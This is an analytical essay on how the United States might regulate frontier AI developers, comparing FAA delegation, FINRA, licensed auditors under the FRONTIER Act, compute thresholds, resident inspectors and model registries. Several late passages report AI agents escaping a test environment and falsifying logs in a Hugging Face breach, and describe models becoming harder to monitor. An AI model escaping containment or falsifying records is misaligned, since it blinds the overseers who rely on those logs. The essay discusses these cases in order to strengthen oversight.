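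In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed in July that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, paid for mostly by the industry. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Eventually the body would write tests that the companies had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

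Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted the watchdog to have a board with an independent majority and hoped it would be running by the end of the year. Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that the AI companies' leaders disagree mainly about whether the government alone should have the final say.

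David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said Hassabis's idea had merit but attacked Amodei's. He called a federal agency a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for long lines. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese companies faced no such delay, and that frontier AI was too powerful to centralize. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, that most people support licensing drivers, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Amodei had already argued that the effect of regulation depends on the specific rules, and that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies.

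The comparison with restaurants is a fair answer to the claim that safety rules destroy competition, but not to Sacks's complaint about queues, because a restaurant doesn't have to wait for an inspector each time it adds a dish. An AI company's wait would depend on the number of qualified testers, and a government that could use private testers would have more of them. Sacks's complaint is therefore partly an argument for delegating testing.

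### How an airplane gets certified

A new airliner goes through roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA decides which of its safety rules apply and writes special conditions for any feature that the rules did not anticipate.
2. The manufacturer submits plans that explain how it will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, inspection or flight test. The FAA decides which of these findings to make itself and which to delegate.
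3. The manufacturer carries out the plans. FAA pilots fly some of the tests.
4. The FAA issues the type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets every rule.
5. The FAA approves the factory's system for building the airplane to that design, and each finished airplane then needs its own certificate.
6. Airlines and the manufacturer report failures in service. The FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

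A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply to amend the existing certificate. It then has to meet the latest rules mainly for the parts it has changed.

Certifying an airliner requires thousands of separate findings, and the FAA has relied on outsiders for some of them since before the Second World War. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers and directly supervised this part of their work, though the manufacturers paid their salaries. Under a 2005 rule, a manufacturer can instead select and manage a unit of such people itself. Boeing's unit dates from 2009.

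Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person on board. Delegation does not explain all of this, since pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also became safer, but it was evidently compatible with one of the best safety records of any industry.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the original 737 in the 1960s. The MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, was an update with larger engines. The engines changed how the airplane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off the software repeatedly until the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019. The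 two accidents killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move the stabilizer on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not.

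Boeing's engineers also underestimated what would happen if MCAS went wrong. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy the airplane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less severe, assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds, and that rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react. House investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

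Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per airplane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The FAA left MCAS out of the pilots' manual at Boeing's request. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

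The official inquiries differed over how much to blame delegation. In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It cited a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees who acted for the agency said they had seen undue pressure. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 45. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that Congress should improve rather than replace it.

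Congress took that advice in December 2020, passing a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees could act on the agency's behalf. The law also barred managers from interfering with those employees and made manufacturers disclose safety-critical software. In 2019, the FAA had also stopped letting Boeing certify each finished MAX. It did not begin to return that job until September 2025, when it let Boeing do it on alternate weeks.

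The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company tell its regulator what to examine. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's employees because they knew more than its own staff did, but it also depended on Boeing to say which parts of the design deserved attention. An AI company that decided for itself which of a model's abilities were dangerous enough to test would have the same advantage over its regulator.

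AI testers would also have a harder job than Boeing's engineers. An engineer acting for the FAA checks a wing against rules the agency has refined over decades. Frontier models have no comparable rulebook, so a private tester would often have to decide what counts as safe as well as whether a model meets that standard.

### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress let stockbrokers police themselves, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had too few staff to watch thousands of firms. The brokers set up a body whose successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), took its present form in 2007 and covers more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public must join. FINRA's staff of roughly 4,000 set examinations for brokers, inspect firms, search trading data for manipulation, and fine or suspend those who break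 the rules. The industry pays for this through fees.

The SEC is meant to stop the industry from running FINRA in its own interest. FINRA has to submit new rules to the SEC, which can also add to or delete its existing rules (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Twelve of FINRA's governors come from outside the industry and ten from inside it.

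Courts require something like this arrangement, because Congress may not give government power to a private body that no public official controls. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A standards body that could keep a model off the market on its own authority would probably face the same legal objection, so Hassabis's plan would need a federal agency to make the final decision.

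Supervision has sometimes worked, though in the case of Nasdaq it took outsiders to expose the problem. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used public trading data to show that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which cost investors money. The brokers' self-regulatory body had failed to stop the practice. In 1996, after its own investigation, the SEC made that body separate its regulatory work from the running of the Nasdaq market and spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

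FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, and the SEC received six substantial complaints about him, but none of them uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

Critics say FINRA is still too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it used that power on none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved the label. In a 2019 study, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and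 that 44 percent of those who lost their jobs over it found another job in the industry within a year. They could do that research because FINRA publishes advisers' records, a useful practice for an AI body to copy.

### Would a FINRA suit five companies?

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can usually risk offending any one of them. An AI body would get most of its funding from five leading developers. If its budget were $200 million a year and the five split it equally, each would pay $40 million, and losing one would cut the budget by a fifth.

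Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, would reduce this dependence by charging the companies that supply computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. Under his proposal, developers would elect the industry's governors as a group, those governors would be a minority on the board, and both sides of the board would have to agree on new independent governors. A federal agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

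His strongest argument is that a private body could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. He puts their pay at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies offer. He adds that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may be harder to use for political ends than a government regulator. That would partly address Haskins's fear of a politicized AI agency, though the companies could still put pressure on the board.

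In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise difficulties that stockbroking never posed. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. They also compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks and other issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry fund shared testing equipment, but not the work of deciding what "safe" means.

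### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another form of delegation in 2023, called regulatory markets. The government would specify the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients fell short of those results.

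The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this idea through independent verification organizations, the licensed auditors that the MONITOR Act would also use. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a new under secretary of commerce would license them. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their tests and methods.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need such an auditor. Each would choose and hire its own, and would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including systems used only inside the company. At least every six months, the auditor would send the same report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not tone it down first.

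The under secretary would write the rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest. The act also requires a simpler yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own safety policy. The developer pays the auditor for this audit but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

After a bad report, the auditor would recommend corrections, but the release would not automatically stop. The under secretary's rules would set out when a correction became compulsory. If the auditor concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the secretary could then suspend the model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days after a written finding, and would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. Violating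 an order could cost $10 million a day.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model of independent verification, supports the act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The act's most serious gap is that it provides too few of these. An auditor might report in January that a company could not contain its agents and find in July that nothing had improved, but the government still could not use its emergency power unless the danger was immediate.

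The auditor's incentives are better designed. It would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had reported the fault and the company had ignored its advice. This gives auditors a reason to report faults in writing. But catastrophes are rare, so an auditor's carelessness could go unnoticed for years while it kept its license. Near misses such as the Hugging Face breach would give the government earlier evidence of bad work if companies had to report them.

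Auditors would also have to make a political judgment, because the act defines a model as acceptably safe when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A test can measure how often an agent escapes from a closed environment, but it can't settle how many deaths a medical advance is worth, and Congress should not leave that decision to a contractor.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the act the most promising federal proposal so far because it does not fix today's tests in law. But he points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still escape the full audit if it had little revenue. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models just as dangerous. King also expects competition to improve the auditors, since no developer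 wants a slow or incompetent one. But a developer that can choose its auditor may also prefer a lenient one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The 737 MAX case makes this omission look serious, because employees often know about a problem before an auditor does.

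The timetable is another weakness. The duty to hire an auditor would begin a year after the under secretary first licensed an auditor with room for a client, so it would never begin if no auditor qualified.

State law could fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. The July bill would have barred states from adding audit requirements, but under the federal minimum that Trahan proposed in November, Illinois or California could require a tougher audit than federal law did.

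### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29 also relies on auditors, but without a license or a law. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Besides the controls, outside auditors and board committee, the accord calls for an internal team to check that the controls work, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

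In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and used to run the SEC, so he has experience overseeing a self-regulating industry. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the task force and the companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

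According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the controls should stop models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls are a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that missed every date would break no law. The accord may still be useful practice for compulsory audits, because a company that has opened its records to an auditor will find it harder to tell Congress that such audits are impossible.

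### Who should choose the auditor?

The arrangements differ most in how much control they leave to the company:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Who sees the results? | Who can stop a release or sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer and the FAA | The FAA |
| Stockbrokers | FINRA uses its own examiners | FINRA and the SEC | FINRA can suspend a firm, subject to the SEC |
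| Anthropic's plan | The developer, though an agency could assign testers in high-stakes cases | The developer, the agency and, with redactions, the public | The agency, possibly only through a court |
| Hassabis's plan | The standards body | The standards body and the federal agencies it works with | The standards body, once its tests become compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer and the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
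| White House accord | The company | The company and its board committee | Only the company |

Research on pollution suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 factories. Some factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

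Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and their factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can report much more honestly when the company they inspect no longer chooses them.

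Anthropic's plan includes most of these safeguards, but only as options. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. Evaluators would publish their reviews and could openly criticize the company, as long as they didn't reveal its trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would be much stronger if Congress added random assignment and pooled payment.

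It is hard to find auditors who are both expert and independent, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies or used to. A law that excluded them all might leave only auditors the companies could fool. A waiting period before former employees may audit their old company and a ban on owning its shares would be more practical. Private evaluators also need a legal right to see what they ask for. METR and Redwood Research had the skill to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but they accepted limits on what they could examine because OpenAI had given them access voluntarily.

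The small number of frontier AI companies weakens the case for delegation. The FAA needs thousands of compliance findings for each airliner, and FINRA oversees hundreds of thousands of brokers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Achieving this would depend on whether CAISI or a successor could hire enough people.

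An agency too small to do all the testing could still check the testers. If five developers each received two audit reports a year, the agency would have ten to examine. It could repeat some of the tests behind each report, choosing them only after the auditor had finished, and compare the results. The FAA's 45 people could not have checked the work of the 1,500 at Boeing this way.

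## What would a regulator need to see inside AI companies?

An agency that repeats some of an auditor's tests still has to know which models a company has and what it does with them. For now, it would mostly have to rely on what the company tells it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen, though CAISI and its British counterpart also test some models. But CAISI works through voluntary agreements, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), and private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power.

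California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies are supposed to verify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules, but adds that California needs better ways to evaluate models. How much an official could verify depends on the stage a model has reached.

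### Five stages in the life of a model

| Stage | Useful evidence | Who holds it | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chip orders, power contracts, the training plan | The developer, chip sellers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers | Compare the plan with the suppliers' records |
| Training | Computing logs, saved copies of the unfinished model | The developer, and partly its cloud company | Test the saved copies and rerun short stretches of training |
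| Internal deployment | Agents' activity logs, their permissions, staff messages | Almost only the developer | Work inside the company and question its staff |
| Release | Test results, safeguards, the finished weights | The developer, its auditors, sometimes CAISI | Repeat tests and confirm that customers get the tested version |
| Later changes | Update records, new tools, complaints | The developer, its customers, anyone who has downloaded the weights | Keep retesting the live service |

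A large training run is hard to hide from suppliers. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and the developer cannot alter the power company's records. But the regulator can't tell from those records whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It also needs the training plan, which should include the model's size, what the company expects the model to be able to do, and which findings would make the company stop.

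During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model so that a crash does not ruin weeks of work. Inspectors could test these copies for dangerous abilities and use them to check the company's records. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that an inspector pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. If the result matches the second copy, the records are probably genuine. This check needs only a small fraction of the original computing, but the company would have to share its training data.

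The timing of inspections matters because dangerous traits are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Amodei wrote on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Federal inspectors have no right to find out how Anthropic used that time.

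Internal deployment is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, because companies don't have to share the evidence. An inspector would want to know which AI agents can change the company's code or reach the internet, how much of the company's research the agents do, and who can stop them. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks, and the FRONTIER Act would require something similar, but the companies write these summaries themselves.

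Some proposed rules would require much closer observation of AI companies. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, by Wiblin, describes the California governor's recommendation that the state be able to cap the computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. The legislature, which returns on December 7, has not yet acted on it. To enforce a cap, an inspector would have to distinguish AI-run research from human research that uses AI. The distinction is unclear when a scientist types one sentence and agents then run experiments for two days.

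The government has sometimes been able to examine models at release simply by asking. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in early July. The June executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before they share a model with other partners, and states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

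A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would get 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer could generally release the model only if it followed the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, the same default as in the 1938 drug law.

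The regulator must also know that the model it tested is the one the company is selling. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. An inspector could compare hashes to confirm that the weights on the company's servers match the tested ones. This would not detect changes to the filters and tools around the model, which can matter as much as the weights.

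After release, a regulator can open an account and run the same tests every month. This is the only stage where it needs little help from the company, except to see versions reserved for particular customers. If the company has published the weights, nobody can keep track of what other people do to them.

### What 10^26 operations means

A law also has to say which companies must provide this evidence. California's law and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. This is the total for the whole training process, including later modifications to the model.

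Nobody counts the operations one by one. For most language models, engineers use a simple estimate:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

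*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

An inspector can check that answer against the hardware. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips, each of which can perform up to about 989 trillion operations a second. In practice, training might use 40 percent of that capacity:

*30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25*

The two results differ by about 16 percent, so comparing them would expose a company that reported half the true figure. Llama 3.1 was well below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold on the same chips would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips, and would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

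### What the threshold misses

The first well-known exception appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models like these also do better on many tasks when they use more computing to answer a question, and that computing doesn't count as training.

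Later training can also make a model much more capable without adding many operations. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 1 × 10^25 to teach it to find security flaws. The finished model may be far better at hacking, but the law still wouldn't cover it because its total is only 8 × 10^25.

A company could also use a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to write training material for a smaller one, which then needs only 2 × 10^25 of its own. Regulators would have to decide whether the first model's computing counts toward the second's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such questions, including whether failed runs count and whether all of a model's computing is training if it keeps learning while customers use it. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another, and companies would have a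 reason to stay just under the threshold.

The threshold will also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will use more than 10^26 operations to train models that are years behind the frontier, and officials will waste time on them. The better training methods that complicate chip counts will also let companies train some dangerous models below the threshold. A regulator could revise the number, but no single number solves both problems.

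Training computation still has two advantages. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it without understanding the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use as a trigger. Exceeding a computation threshold is a reasonably good reason for a regulator to question a company, though the regulator would have a poor reason to stop asking questions just because a model fell below it.

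### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to particular models. It would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their risky products change quickly. A company-based law would cover o1-mini automatically because OpenAI made it.

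It would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a company failing to protect secret training methods or to watch for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Spending is easier to verify than operations because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities, though lawyers would argue about which engineers count as AI researchers.

The main gap in a spending rule is that it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company might retrain published weights for a few thousand dollars, or discover a much cheaper way to develop a model. The rule might also cover a retailer that spends heavily on harmless recommendation software. Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a role for rules about models and uses, so their proposal does not have to address every risk by itself.

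Congress has mostly mixed the two approaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, heavier duties apply to a developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, has more than $50 million in revenue, and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company that spent billions on several smaller models would not face these duties.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A brand-new system could not meet the revenue requirement. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and models that a company keeps to itself, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the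 sponsors introduced the bill.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed the framework closest to the banking model. It would require AI companies to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, so a regulator could hold them responsible for false reports. But the framework doesn't yet define "AI company".

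The European Union has a useful fix for both methods. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and it can also designate smaller models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Officials may consider a model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it. An American law could cover every company above a spending threshold and let the regulator add a smaller company whose model showed a dangerous ability. The regulator would have to give written reasons, and the company could appeal.

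### Inspectors who work on site

Regulators receive documents after companies have made their decisions, so some industries have inspectors who stay on site. The SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Its sponsors, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

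The models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in meaningful control of research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers for serious and immediate dangers. Amodei has endorsed part of the idea, proposing independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

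The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They can go nearly anywhere without notice, and the company isn't allowed to warn its workers that an inspector is coming. This lets them see how people behave on an ordinary day, which they couldn't learn from a safety report. But having inspectors on site is not enough. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Resident inspectors had known about some of the warning signs, but neither they nor their superiors had followed up.

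Large banks have resident examiners too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had dozens of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trading unit out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not pursued repeated breaches of the unit's risk limits. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX.

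Meat inspectors have the most direct power. Since 1906, American slaughterhouses selling across state lines have needed federal inspectors to examine the animals and carcasses, so production stops if the inspectors stay away. For most of the 20th century, inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell. In 1993, four children died from hamburgers contaminated with a strain of *E. coli*, which no inspector could have seen. The Agriculture Department then made plants identify the points where contamination could enter and keep records of their checks, and it began its own salmonella testing.

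AI evaluators would face the same difficulty as the meat inspectors before 1993. Evaluators could sit beside researchers all day and learn little about what a model might do, so they would also need to run their own tests and read the companies' records.

The SAFE AI Act would let regulators stop a company from using a model internally until it passed a government test, a power that nuclear and bank inspectors rarely use over individual decisions. This would close the gap left by a license tied to release, but the law would need a workable definition of internal use. Researchers try out a model continually during training, and requiring a government test before each trial would halt their work. If all trials were exempt, however, a company could describe months of real work as a trial. A clearer rule would require the test before a model first gets access to the company's code, the internet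 or the means to run experiments unsupervised. The initial tests would have to take place in a sealed environment.

### When an inspector relies on company logs

Even an evaluator inside an AI company would learn most of what its agents do from the company's logs. Companies run far more agents than people can watch, so they use automated systems, including other AI models, to read the logs and flag suspicious behavior.

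Monitoring of AI models is becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the newest models are harder to oversee than earlier ones. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents after testing it for three weeks. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. Nat Purser, who works at a research institute that wants compulsory AI audits, told the AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

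A log with no alerts may mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitoring missed a problem. In the Hugging Face breach, agents falsified some of the records. An inspector should get a copy of the raw records as the computers produce them, stored where neither agents nor ordinary employees can change it. Network traffic, cloud bills and reports from outside victims can reveal activity that the company's logs omit.

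Inspectors should also test the monitoring system. Suppose they secretly insert 200 harmless imitations of bad behavior into the records, and the system flags 180, or 90 percent. If it also flagged 45 real cases that month, the true number was probably about 50 (45 ÷ 0.9). This assumes that real cases are as easy to spot as planted ones. If they are harder to spot and the system catches only half, the true number was 90, so inspectors should treat 50 as a cautious minimum.

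Airport security shows why undercover tests are worth doing. In 2015, news leaked that testers had carried fake weapons and explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints' records of confiscated items could not have revealed this, because they only include what screeners caught.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has some of these powers. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were already on the European market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

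A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that one will. The Commission can demand the model's technical documents and safety test results. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has obeyed the law, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API, or for deeper access, including source code.

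The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information. A company with $100 billion in revenue could owe $3 billion. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but that doesn't exempt it from the law.

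No American regulator has authority over AI models comparable to that of the EU's AI Office, but the AI Office investigates by sending requests to companies and has no permanent inspectors inside them. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. A model that an American developer uses only for its own research in California may fall outside it. The EU's powers are therefore weakest while a model is used only inside the company, when outsiders also have the least evidence about it.

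### Registering models and agents

The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large developers showing who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The registry would give a regulator a list of companies to start from, but it wouldn't identify every model they have.

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the regulatory markets proposal, suggested with two other colleagues that the models themselves be registered. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) sets out a version in which a developer would report a model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, the tests it had undergone, and its known abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The information would go only to the government, as tax returns do, and companies would face penalties for leaving things out.

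Enforcement would rely on business customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it, just as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Foreign developers would have to register to sell to American buyers. If the government suspended a registration, customers' software could detect the change and stop using the model, perhaps within minutes.

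Relying on buyers to check a model's registration doesn't work for models used only inside the company, because they have no buyers. Congress could fix this by requiring registration before training or internal use. Buyer checks also don't work for criminals who download a model's weights, because they won't look at the registry, and that problem has no obvious solution.

Hadfield would also register AI agents so that their owners could be identified. A website could refuse agents without a valid registration, or report an agent that misbehaved by its registration number. Hugging Face might have found the source of its July break-in sooner if the agents responsible had carried such a number, but agents that had escaped their test environment might not have carried one. Registration would therefore mostly help websites separate agents with a known owner from everything else.

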